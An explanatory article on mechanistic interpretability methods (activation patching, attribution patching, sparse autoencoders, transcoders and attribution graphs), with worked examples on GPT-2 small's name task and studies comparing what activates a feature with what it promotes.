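# Attribution patching and circuit tracing: crediting a language model's predictions to its internal features

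## What does it mean to credit a prediction to something inside the model?

Attribution patching and circuit tracing are techniques in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Both start from a single prediction of a language model and work back to the internal parts that produced it. Attribution patching estimates how much the prediction would change if each part had taken a different value, and it does this for many parts at once. Circuit tracing produces a graph of the parts, with a number for how strongly each one affects the next. Both build on activation patching, an older and slower experiment in which a researcher changes one part, reruns the model and looks at how the prediction differs. For most researchers in the field, crediting a prediction to a part means claiming that the prediction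 would have been different if that part had been different.

### How a transformer arrives at a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The models discussed here are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and carry that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Each token position has its own running total, which researchers call the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, the stream is 768 numbers wide and passes through 12 layers.

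The additions come from two sources. Attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 12 per layer, move information between positions: for each position a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, collects information in proportion to the weights, and adds a transformed copy to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It feeds the stream through a wide row of simple nonlinear units, the neurons, and adds a weighted sum of their activations back in. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write a layer in one line:

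zˡ = zˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here z is the residual stream at a given position, l is the layer number, a is the summed output of that layer's attention heads, and m is the output of its MLP.

After the last layer, the model normalises (rescales) the residual stream at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

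Because the stream is a sum, a logit is very nearly a sum too. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use this to split the logit of the correct next token into one contribution from each component, which they call the component's direct effect. A component is any internal part whose activation a researcher can change, such as a head, a neuron, or a whole layer's output. The direct effect is an incomplete measure of credit because it leaves out how a component changes the inputs of every later layer.

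### Neurons and features

A single neuron rarely stands for one thing, so it is a less natural unit to credit than it looks. A neuron that responds to names on one set of prompts may do something unrelated on another. The usual explanation is superposition. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a network as representing each property of the text with a combination of several neurons, while each neuron takes part in several such combinations. The network can then represent more properties than it has neurons, with little interference as long as each property is rare and few of them turn up together.

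A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that researchers train on a model's activations to undo this overlap. Its encoder takes an activation vector h, multiplies it by a matrix, adds an offset and (in the simplest version) sets every negative result to zero. Out comes a much longer list of numbers, f₁ to fₙ. The decoder then tries to rebuild h from that list:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

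Each d is a fixed direction and b is a constant. Training penalises two things, the error in the rebuilt vector and the amount of activity in the list, so that for any one token nearly all the f are zero and a small number of them account for most of h. Each unit of the list is a feature. People can look at the texts on which a feature is active and try to name it. They can also intervene on it, by giving f₁ another value and adding the change, times d₁, back into the model, and so a feature can serve as a component like any head or neuron. (Attribution graphs use a relative of the sparse autoencoder, the transcoder, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input.)

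Researchers disagree about how much this tells us about the model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that training produces a sparse description that reconstructs the training activations well. This doesn't show that the description is the only one available, or that its features are the quantities the model's computation depends on. Interventions can test for that dependence, one feature at a time.

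### One number to explain

Crediting a prediction requires a number that represents it, called the metric. For example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduces a task called indirect object identification with the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", and the metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

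Over 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small scored 3.56 on average and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference between logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so a score of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because much of the probability goes to words that are neither name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same model and task, reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, presumably for the same reason, since the right name there probably has to score higher than every other word in the vocabulary.

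Subtracting one name's logit from the other's isolates the model's choice between these two people. A head that raises the logits of all names equally may matter a lot to the prediction that a name comes next, but its effect cancels in the subtraction. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) also prefer logit differences to probabilities because components add to logits. Adding 2 to a logit can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

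The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" can rise because the logit for "Mary" rose or because the logit for "John" fell, so both are worth checking. Nanda also found that a constant term in GPT-2 small raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", whatever the sentence. Averaging over pairs of sentences in which the two names swap roles cancels this effect.

Last, we need a second prompt for comparison. In the running example, it is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Changing one word swaps the two people's roles and makes "John" the right answer. The metric is still "Mary" minus "John", so it turns negative. We call the first prompt the original prompt and the second the contrast prompt, though they are often called "clean" and "corrupted" in papers.

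### Activation patching, step by step

1. Run the model on the original prompt and note the metric.
2. Run it on the contrast prompt and save the activation of every component at every position.
3. Pick a component, say one attention head at the final position. Run the original prompt again, and when the computation reaches that head, overwrite its output with the saved one. Let all later layers run as usual on the altered stream.
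4. Note the metric again. The effect is the new value minus the old one.
5. Go back to step 3 with the next component.

Suppose the original prompt scores +3, the contrast prompt scores −3, and patching one head lowers the original run's score to +1.5. The effect is −1.5, a quarter of the distance between the two prompts. Because the score fell, the head's original activation was supporting "Mary". Researchers often divide the effect by the full distance, so that a patch that changes nothing gets 0 and a patch that moves the score all the way to the contrast prompt's gets 1.

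Nanda ran the experiment on a nearly identical sentence but in the opposite direction, patching original activations into the contrast run. Each patch replaced the whole residual stream at one layer and position. In the early layers, only patching at the name in the second clause made a difference. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect shifted to the final position and stayed there. Positions before the second clause couldn't have had any effect, because the two prompts are the same up to that point.

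The experiment traces where information about the giver travels, but not what happens to it on the way. As Nanda notes, the heads in layers 7 and 8 might pass on the result of an earlier check for repeated names, or they might carry the giver's name to the end of the sentence, where later heads rule it out. The measurements fit both explanations. Wang and colleagues needed a longer series of experiments to settle on the first.

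### The contrast decides the question

A patch can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Everything the prompts have in common (both are English, both call for a name) stays the same through the swap, and the components that handle it show no effect however much they matter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, the contrast prompt accordingly "essentially defines the task". Heimersheim and Nanda list several contrasts for the name task. Carried over to the running example, they look like this:

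| Names in the contrast prompt | What has changed | What patching can pick out |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | who gives | which name is the answer, and where it stood in the first clause |
| John and Mary … Mary | every name swapped for the other | which name is the answer, with its place held fixed |
| Mary and John … Alice | a third person gives | whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | all the names | everything relevant to the task |

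The choice of which names to change in the prompt can greatly affect which components get credit. Wang and colleagues had identified three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) searched for these heads in the same model. They found at most one when they changed only the name in the second clause. When they changed the names in the first clause, and the answer along with them, nearly every variant of the method found all three.

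Some experiments don't use a contrast prompt. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero to test what happens when it contributes nothing. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), which is for studying reward models, offers this method for cases where no matched pair exists. But zero is an arbitrary value. Later layers may depend on a component's usual output as a kind of constant, and removing it would disturb processing unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and used averages instead.

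Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes only the information that varies across those prompts. If every reference sentence repeats a name, the average still encodes that repetition, so the ablation fails to remove information the task depends on. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

A third substitute is random noise. Zhang and Nanda added it to the vector of the name in the second clause and measured the attention of the Name Mover Heads. On normal prompts, these heads place an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they place 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one, a pattern that neither version of the sentence produces. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training, and they recommend swapping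 in another real name wherever the prompts allow it.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts these replacements on a single scale, where the component's value on the original prompt is +1, its value on the contrast prompt is −1, and the midpoint is 0. If a neuron's activation is 5 on the original and 3 on the contrast, swapping moves it to −1 and zeroing moves it to −4, which is two and a half times as far. Zero could land elsewhere on the scale for another pair of prompts, so a researcher who zeroes a component across a hundred prompts has in effect run a hundred interventions of different strengths. Replacing the value with an average lands near the midpoint overall, but misses it for individual pairs.

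### What an effect shows

The direction of a patch can change which components it identifies. Putting contrast activations into the original run tests whether a component's normal activation is necessary to keep the answer. Putting original activations into the contrast run tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring the answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. Suppose component C produces the answer only if A and B both have the right values. The first test detects both, because spoiling either one spoils the answer. The second detects neither, because restoring either one leaves the other wrong. If C needs only one of the two, the second test detects both, because restoring either one brings the answer back, and the first detects neither, because spoiling only one does nothing.

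A component can be sufficient to restore a prediction even when the prediction also depends on other components. One toy model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" forward and a neuron that combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's activation alone brings back "Prize", but the head still matters because the restored activation already reflects the head's output.

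Some components have effects of the opposite sign. Two heads in GPT-2 small work against the right name, so removing their contribution raises the score. Detecting such components can depend on the metric. Zhang and Nanda patched original activations into contrast runs where the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so a patch could lower that probability by at most 0.03 on average. They detected only one of the two heads when they used probability as the metric, but both when they used the logit difference.

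An intervention can have a moderate effect just by damaging the model's computation. The two prompts in the running example score roughly +x and −x, so any intervention that removes the model's preference between the two names brings the score to zero, about half the distance from one prompt's score to the other's. A head with a score of one half may therefore carry half of the relevant information, or replacing its output may simply have disrupted the model.

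The absence of an effect is even harder to interpret, because other parts of the model can compensate for the part removed. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for people outside the field, uses the rule that if the output is unchanged, the relevant information was elsewhere. Wang and colleagues had already found a counterexample. When they removed all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, made up the loss. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout.

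Rushing and Nanda measured how common this is by replacing the outputs of single heads with outputs from unrelated text, in models from several families. Removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct logit should lower that logit by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, something downstream has restored 0.3. They found such compensation for many heads in the later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original loss. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation alone, because removing a head's output tends to shrink the residual stream, and dividing by a smaller norm enlarges what is left.

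Ahmad and colleagues doubt that any part steps in when another fails. They argue that the compensating parts are counterweights, which already oppose the main signal in the intact model in proportion to its strength, so the opposition weakens when the signal does. They tested this in four models by changing the main neurons' activations in graded steps on a task of judging statements true or false. Of the 81 downstream directions they examined, 68 responded roughly linearly (52 as counterweights, the others as reinforcements). In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could reach also responded this way, all as counterweights. A linear response is hard to reconcile with a part that stays inactive until another fails. Still, the main evidence comes from one task at one token position, and three of the ten heads did not fit. On either account, the effect measured by patching is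 what remains after every later layer has responded.

A clear effect shows only that changing this activation in this way, on prompts like these, changes the metric by this much. Joshi and colleagues insist that this does not show that the component is *the* mechanism, or that it does the same job on other text.

### The cost of asking

Patching requires a separate forward pass, or complete run of the model, for each component and each prompt. The running example has 14 tokens and GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing every head at every position takes 2,016 runs. Testing the model's 36,864 neurons in the same way takes more than 500,000 runs for a single sentence, and researchers usually average over hundreds of sentences. Sparse autoencoders add still more candidates, although researchers can skip features that are inactive on both prompts. Nanda calculates that GPT-2 XL, a larger version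 of the model, would need 120,000 runs for the attention heads alone on a 100-token prompt. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the same effects with two forward passes and one backward pass, which take about as much computation as four runs.

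## Why is what activates a feature different from what the feature does to the prediction?

When a feature is active depends on the weights before it in the model, while its effect on the prediction depends on the weights after it. Changing all the later layers would leave the feature active on exactly the same text, but could completely change its effect on the prediction. So a feature that is active on text about tourism might not make the word "tourism" more likely, or even affect the next word at all. Researchers tend to name features after the text that activates them, and readers can easily mistake such a name for a description of the feature's effect on the prediction.

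The word "feature" adds to the confusion. In most of machine learning, a feature is an input variable, such as a pixel, a word or a column of a spreadsheet, and "feature attribution" usually means dividing the credit for an output among these variables. The features of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder are not input variables, so crediting them is a separate calculation from crediting the words of the prompt, and the two can give very different results.

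### Three quantities

Take a token, a feature that the token helps to activate, and the metric. We can ask how much the token contributes to the feature, how much the feature contributes to the metric, and how much the token contributes to the metric overall. All of these can take the form of a gradient times an activation. The gradient is the rate at which one number changes as another changes slightly. Multiplying it by the second number's current value estimates how much the first number would lose if the second went to zero. (With a contrast prompt, attribution patching uses the change in activation between the two prompts instead.)

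Write x for the token's input, f for the feature's activation and M for the metric:

- token to feature: x · ∂f/∂x
- feature to prediction: f · ∂M/∂f
- token to prediction: x · ∂M/∂x

In a real model a token enters as a vector, so we multiply each entry by its own gradient and add up the results. The chain rule of calculus links the three quantities. If the token can reach the metric only through the features f₁ to fₙ of one layer, then

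x · ∂M/∂x = Σᵢ x · (∂fᵢ/∂x) · (∂M/∂fᵢ)

Each term on the right corresponds to one path from the token through one feature to the metric. The token's credit is the sum of these terms, so large positive and negative terms can cancel and leave it small.

### A worked example

Suppose two tokens, with x₁ = x₂ = 1, feed three features. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

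- f₁ = ReLU(2x₁) = 2
- f₂ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) = 3
- f₃ = ReLU(5x₁) = 5
- M = 3f₁ − 3f₂ + 0f₃ = −3

Here are all the paths:

| | through f₁ | through f₂ | through f₃ | token's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first token | +6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| second token | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| feature's credit | +6 | −9 | 0 | −3 |

For example, the first token contributes 2 to f₂, and each unit of f₂ lowers the metric by 3, so that path contributes −6 to the metric. Each column sum is a feature's credit, and each row sum is a token's credit. Both sets of credits add up to −3, the value of the metric.

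The most active feature, f₃, gets no credit because the metric doesn't depend on it. A ranking by activation would put it first. f₃ would also be the easiest to name, since it is strongly active whenever the first token is present.

The first token's credit of zero correctly measures its net effect on the metric. If we set x₁ to 0, then f₁ and f₃ fall to 0, f₂ falls to 1, and the metric is still −3. But this token supplies all of f₁ and two thirds of f₂, the only features that affect the metric here. Switching off f₁ alone would take the metric from −3 to −9, and switching off f₂ alone would take it to +6. The token's credit is zero because its effects through these two features cancel.

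Whether they cancel depends on the rest of the prompt. If x₂ were −3 instead of 1, f₂ would be zero and the metric would be +6. The first token's credit would also be +6, although neither the token nor its connections have changed.

In a real model, features have constant terms and thresholds, so the token contributions alone don't add up to the feature's activation. Adding the credits of features in different layers can also count the same effect twice. This happens, for example, when a feature in layer 3 affects the prediction through a feature in layer 10.

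Activation is a poor guide to credit in real models too. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that introduced attribution graphs for cross-layer transcoders, compared several ways of predicting how much the output would change when a feature was switched off. A feature's influence in the graph was a significantly better predictor than its activation. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), also at Anthropic, extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet and used both attribution and ablation to study them as intermediate steps on particular prompts. They acknowledge that they lacked rigorous ways to test whether the features capture the model's computations.

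### Describing a feature from either side

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) distinguish an encoder view of a sparse autoencoder's features, which covers the inputs that activate them, from a decoder view, which covers the directions they add to the output. When they trained autoencoders on the open model Llama-3.1-8B, they began with each feature's encoder weights pointing the same way as its decoder direction. They didn't do this for transcoders, because a transcoder's inputs and outputs follow different distributions. Neither training objective includes the model's prediction, so neither rewards a feature for promoting the words that activate it.

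An input-side account describes a feature by the tokens and contexts that activate it. Researchers usually run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and ask another language model what they have in common. An output-side account describes a feature by how its activity changes the prediction. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to write one that need little compute. The first, called the logit lens, treats the feature's decoder direction as if it were the final residual stream, normalises it and multiplies it by the output matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. The second runs the model on 32 random prompts while holding the feature at a high activation, and records which logits change most on average. A language model then turns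 the list of tokens into a description.

Two tests checked the descriptions, one for what activates the feature and one for how the feature affects the output. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature if the description was right and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced higher activation on average. For the output test, a judge model read the description and three sets of generated text, one produced by amplifying the described feature and the other two by amplifying random features. The judge had to pick the set produced by amplifying the described feature.

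Descriptions from activating examples did better on the input test, and descriptions from token lists did better on the output test, in every model and for every type of feature. In the output test on features from the residual stream of Gemma-2, a family of open Google models, the judge picked the right text for 49% of the descriptions from activating examples, compared with 57% and 55% for the two output-side methods. Since guessing would give 33%, the activating examples conveyed fairly little about what the features did. The token lists were only somewhat better, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test noisy.

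Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best results on both tests, and one example suggests why. One feature is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature is about figurative wars, such as trade wars, bidding wars and culture wars, which neither observation would have suggested alone.

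Both accounts summarise a feature over many texts, but its credit is measured for one metric on one prompt. A feature with a clear output-side account can therefore get no credit, for example if the metric is the difference between two logits and the feature changes both equally.

### How often the two sides differ

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, compared what activates a feature with what it promotes in a larger sample of 250 features from Gemma-2-2B. They took 50 features from each of five layers, from the first to near the last. A language-model agent wrote separate descriptions of what activated each feature and what the feature promoted, tested them, and revised them for up to ten rounds.

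The input description passed if at least 80% of the prompts that matched it activated the feature and at least 80% of near misses did not. To test the output description, the agent changed the feature's activation in text where it was already active, usually at the token where it was strongest, and recorded which logits rose and fell. A judge model scored the description by the share of the total rise it covered, with a deduction for any falling tokens it wrongly included. The pass mark was 0.5, where 1 is full coverage with no deduction. A second model agreed with 87% of the judge's pass-or-fail decisions on output descriptions.

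For 215 of the 250 features, both descriptions passed. Liu and colleagues sorted these by how the two meanings were related, with help from a language model and their own review:

| Relation between the two sides | Share | Example: what activates it | Example: what it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| same core concept | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| different concepts with a clear link | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
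| no established link | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The two meanings were therefore not equivalent for 70.7% of these features. How much that matters depends on the feature. Someone who called the second example a tourism feature would be roughly right about its output. Another feature in the middle group is active on the word "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions, labels it "Isolation and individualism", which doesn't indicate that the feature promotes strongly negative words.

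The 70.7% also depends on how strictly one reads "same core concept". Gur-Arieh and colleagues had earlier sorted 100 Gemma features by hand, again using only features whose input and output descriptions had both passed. They judged the two descriptions similar in 41% of cases. In 23% the output description was a broader version of the input description, in another 23% the two combined into a fuller account, and in 13% they had no clear relation. The samples and categories differ, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, but in both, fewer than half of the features had matching descriptions and a small minority had wholly unrelated ones. Both studies also left out features that nobody could describe reliably from both sides, and those may not follow the same pattern.

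### Early and late layers

Where a feature sits in the model makes a large difference to which account is informative. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features a separate score for each side. They began with the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranked highest for a feature. The input score is the fraction of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at whichever token on the list the model then ranked highest. With r for that token's rank, p for its probability and V for the size of the vocabulary, they computed

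P = (1 − r/V) · p

and took P with the feature amplified minus P without it.

In a sample of 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between scored low on both, and very few features in any layer scored high on both.

One feature in layer 8 of the smaller model is active on words like "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it by a small or medium amount had no visible effect. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as it might if the previous word had been "primary". In layer 22, a feature whose logit-lens tokens were all forms of "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount made the model write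 a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

The "primary" feature does affect the output, but the logit lens gives the wrong word because it covers only the direct route from the feature to the logits and leaves out everything later layers do with the feature's contribution. It leaves out little for a feature near the end of the model, but later layers may account for nearly all of an early feature's effect. Ameisen and colleagues likewise found lists of promoted tokens more meaningful for features in later layers.

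Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, offer an explanation, based on the model's weights, for why the logit lens produces a coherent list of tokens for an early feature. Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits. An early feature that detects a token can therefore score highly for that token when a researcher applies the output matrix, whether or not the feature promotes the token in the model's prediction.

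Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices for input and output, and its features match the two at different depths. Liu and Deng counted the features whose ten highest-scoring tokens were similar in spelling and meaning, with the scores concentrated on few tokens. When they compared decoder directions with the output matrix, almost no early features qualified, but more than half of those in the last layer did. When they compared encoder weights with the input matrix, many early features qualified, but almost none did after the first third of the model. Gemma uses one matrix for both, so a neat list of "promoted" tokens for an early Gemma feature may be a second record of what activates it. The input score of Arad and colleagues depends on overlap between the tokens that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes, so it would presumably be low in the early layers of Llama even for features that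 detect tokens well.

### Choosing features to change the output

The difference between what activates a feature and what it does to the prediction matters for steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a concept, here by amplifying a feature. A researcher who picks a feature because it is active on text about the concept may get one that does little to produce such text. Sparse autoencoder features had been relatively ineffective on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, and Arad and colleagues suspected that poor feature selection was part of the reason.

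Arad and colleagues reran AxBench on Gemma-2-9B and discarded features with output scores below 0.1. This raised the average steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 in layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31. The filtered features scored roughly three times as high as AxBench's published results for autoencoder features in those layers, which were 0.19 and 0.14. But the unfiltered features had already beaten the published scores by a wide margin, so the filter can't account for the whole improvement. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both layers.

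Liu and colleagues later tried the same output-score filter on 500 concept-feature pairs in Gemma-2-2B and compared it with a language-model judge that was given descriptions of both the concept and the feature. Over the full range of how many features were kept, the judge did 30.5% better than the output score and 23.2% better than no selection. If both percentages refer to the same measure, the output score did slightly worse than no filter. The effect of pushing a feature strongly on one neutral prompt may not predict very well what the feature does in other text.

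A common way to choose features for steering is to take those whose activations correlate most strongly with a behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that, across several tasks and steering methods, these features were not the best choice for producing the behaviour.

### Features that act through attention

Some features affect the prediction mainly by changing which positions attention heads take information from, and a list of the tokens a feature promotes can miss this effect entirely. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one, and gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query better. A feature's decoder direction can alter the query, which changes where the feature's own position attends. It can also alter the key, which changes how much later positions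 attend to the feature's position.

Liu and Deng looked for features of this kind using only model weights. For every pair of features in a layer, they calculated how strongly each head in the next layer would match one as a query with the other as a key, and turned these scores into simulated attention. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its simulated attention went to ten features. They called a feature a key hub if the ten features that attended to it most gave it more than 25% of their attention on average. They found both types at every depth in all three models they examined.

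They then removed individual features from real runs, using the prompt on which each feature was most active, and measured the change in the head they had identified. For comparison, they removed another feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of the same length. They tested 35 sets of up to 100 pairs of features. For query specialists, the median effect on attention was 43 to 2,161 times that of the comparison feature, depending on the set. For key hubs, it was 9 to 37 times as large. The chosen feature had the larger effect in at least 88% of pairs in every set.

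This is good evidence that the weights identify features that actually affect attention. The size of the effect is less clear, since a ratio can be huge just because the comparison feature hardly affects the head. The measurements also stop at the next layer's attention. Whether a shift in attention changes the predicted next word depends on what the head then collects and what later layers do with it.

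### Where activating examples mislead

A pattern in the examples that most activate a unit can come from the dataset as much as from the unit. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied single neurons and other directions in BERT, an early Google language model. Within one dataset, the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron often shared a clear theme, but the same neuron could have a different, equally clear theme in another dataset. One neuron seemed related to song titles until they tested it on 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, where its top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. They attributed this to the geometry of the model's internal space and to the fact that common datasets cover only narrow slices of possible English. They recommended repeating such experiments on several datasets.

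Sparse features should be less prone to this than neurons, because they are meant to separate meanings that neurons mix. But the activations researchers see still depend on the text they use. In some Gemma-2 autoencoders, up to 29% of the features were "dead", meaning they never activated on the reference dataset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled these dead features and wrote new prompts from the tokens that each one promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the sampled features from the residual stream and 9% of those from MLP layers. The prompt that worked was often just a start-of-text marker and one token.

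The examples that activate a feature most strongly can also be a poor guide to what it does on a particular prompt, where its activation may be far below its maximum. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, the features they grouped under his name included one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan", and which would have seemed irrelevant to basketball if judged by its strongest activations.

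### What crediting tokens leaves out

Crediting tokens avoids the problem of naming features, since everyone can read the prompt. It shows which words matter to the prediction, which may be enough for someone who wants to know which word to change. But a token's credit is a single net figure, so it can't show opposing effects like those in GPT-2 small's name task, where some heads raise the score of the right name and others lower it. As in the worked example, a credit of zero may mean that the token does nothing or that it has two large effects that cancel out.

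Some methods for crediting inputs have a more basic fault: their results are insensitive to whether the model has been trained. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found this fault in a class of methods then popular for crediting an image model's output to pixels. Such a method may produce a plausible picture of what matters in an image, but the picture reveals little about what the model has learned. Not every method of crediting inputs has this fault, and comparing a trained model with an untrained one is a simple way to check.

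### When the input side is the right one to describe

Researchers who want to use a feature to detect a kind of text need to know what activates it and what doesn't. A feature that reliably detects tourism is useful for this whether it promotes "Malibu" or nothing at all. Early features often also need to be described by what activates them, because their effects on the output are indirect and may vary with the context. And once attribution has identified a feature that mattered to a prediction, researchers need to trace the tokens and earlier features that activated it to explain why it was active on that prompt.

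Looking at which inputs activate features can also distinguish features with similar direct effects on the output. Ameisen and colleagues had labelled one feature "sum ends in 5" based on ordinary text. Addition gave them an unusually good way to check the label, because they could plot the feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They had been misled by the next number in the text, which ended in 5.

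Their label was nearly right as a description of the output, since features of this type directly raise the logits of answers ending in 5. But a feature for sums ending in 5 would also be active on 7 + 8 and 2 + 3. Anyone relying on the wrong label would expect suppressing the feature to disrupt 47 + 28, where it isn't active. The correct label places it one step earlier in the calculation, where the model combines two particular digits and passes the result to more general features for the sum. Ameisen and colleagues expect such mistakes to be worse among the dozens of slightly different features related to refusing a request, for which nobody can plot every possible input.

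## How does attribution patching estimate an effect without making the change?

Attribution patching estimates the effect that activation patching would measure, without rerunning the model with the patch in place. It multiplies the slope of the metric with respect to a component's activation by the amount the contrast prompt would change that activation. One backward pass computes the slopes for all components, so estimating a million effects takes little more computation than estimating one.

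### The first-order estimate

Take a single component. Write a for its activation on the original prompt, a′ for its activation on the contrast prompt, and δ for the difference a′ − a. Now treat the metric M as a function of this one activation. The prompt and everything before the component stay fixed, and the later layers respond as they normally would. Activation patching measures

M(a + δ) − M(a)

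For a smooth function, Taylor's theorem expands the first term around a:

M(a + δ) = M(a) + M′(a) · δ + ½ M″(a) · δ² + …

Attribution patching keeps the term with the first power of δ and drops the rest:

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ M′(a) · δ

Suppose M(a) = a², with a = 1 and δ = 0.5. The slope of a² is 2a, or 2 at a = 1, so the estimate is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. The true effect is 1.5² − 1² = 1.25. The estimate is 0.25 too low because it uses the slope at 1, and the curve gets steeper between 1 and 1.5. If δ is halved to 0.25, the estimate is 0.5 and the true effect is 0.5625. The error drops from 20% of the true effect to 11%, which is why the method suits small changes.

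When the activation is a vector, the estimate is the sum over its entries:

∇M(a) · δ = Σⱼ (∂M/∂aⱼ) · (a′ⱼ − aⱼ)

A researcher who has no contrast prompt can use zero as the replacement value. Then δ = −a and the estimate is −a · ∇M(a), which is the negative of gradient times activation from the previous section.

### Which run supplies the gradient

The gradient has to come from the run that the patch would modify, because the estimate concerns how that run's later layers would respond. The other run supplies only the replacement value. To estimate the effect of putting contrast activations into the original run, a researcher takes gradients on the original prompt. Nanda, whose write-up introduced the method, estimated the effect of putting original activations into the contrast run, so he took gradients on the contrast prompt.

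Reversing a change can alter the size of the estimate even when the true effect keeps its size. If a moves from 1.5 back to 1 on the curve a², the slope at the start is 3 and δ is −0.5, so the estimate is −1.5, while the true effect is −1.25. This estimate is too large in magnitude, whereas the estimate for the change from 1 to 1.5 was too small.

In a real model, the true effect can also differ between the two directions, as it did with the logic gates in the first section. Suppose M = a · b, where a and b are both 1 on the original prompt and both 0 on the contrast prompt. Putting the contrast value of a into the original run lowers M from 1 to 0. The gradient with respect to a is b, which is 1, so the estimate is −1. Putting the original value of a into the contrast run leaves M at 0, because b is still 0. The gradient there is also 0, so the estimate is 0. Both estimates are exact, even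 though they differ. A researcher who gets different scores in the two directions therefore has to run a few real patches to find out whether the slope has changed or the true effect has.

### Two forward passes and one backward pass

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the contrast prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the original prompt, save every activation and compute the metric.
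3. Run a backward pass from the metric through the original run, and save the gradient for every activation.
4. For each component, subtract its original activation from its contrast activation, multiply by the gradient entry by entry, and add up the products.

A backward pass starts at the metric and works towards the input, using the chain rule to compute each layer's gradient from that of the layer after it. Training uses the same procedure to work out how to adjust the weights. In attribution patching, the weights stay fixed and the researcher keeps the gradients for the activations, which training also computes but normally discards.

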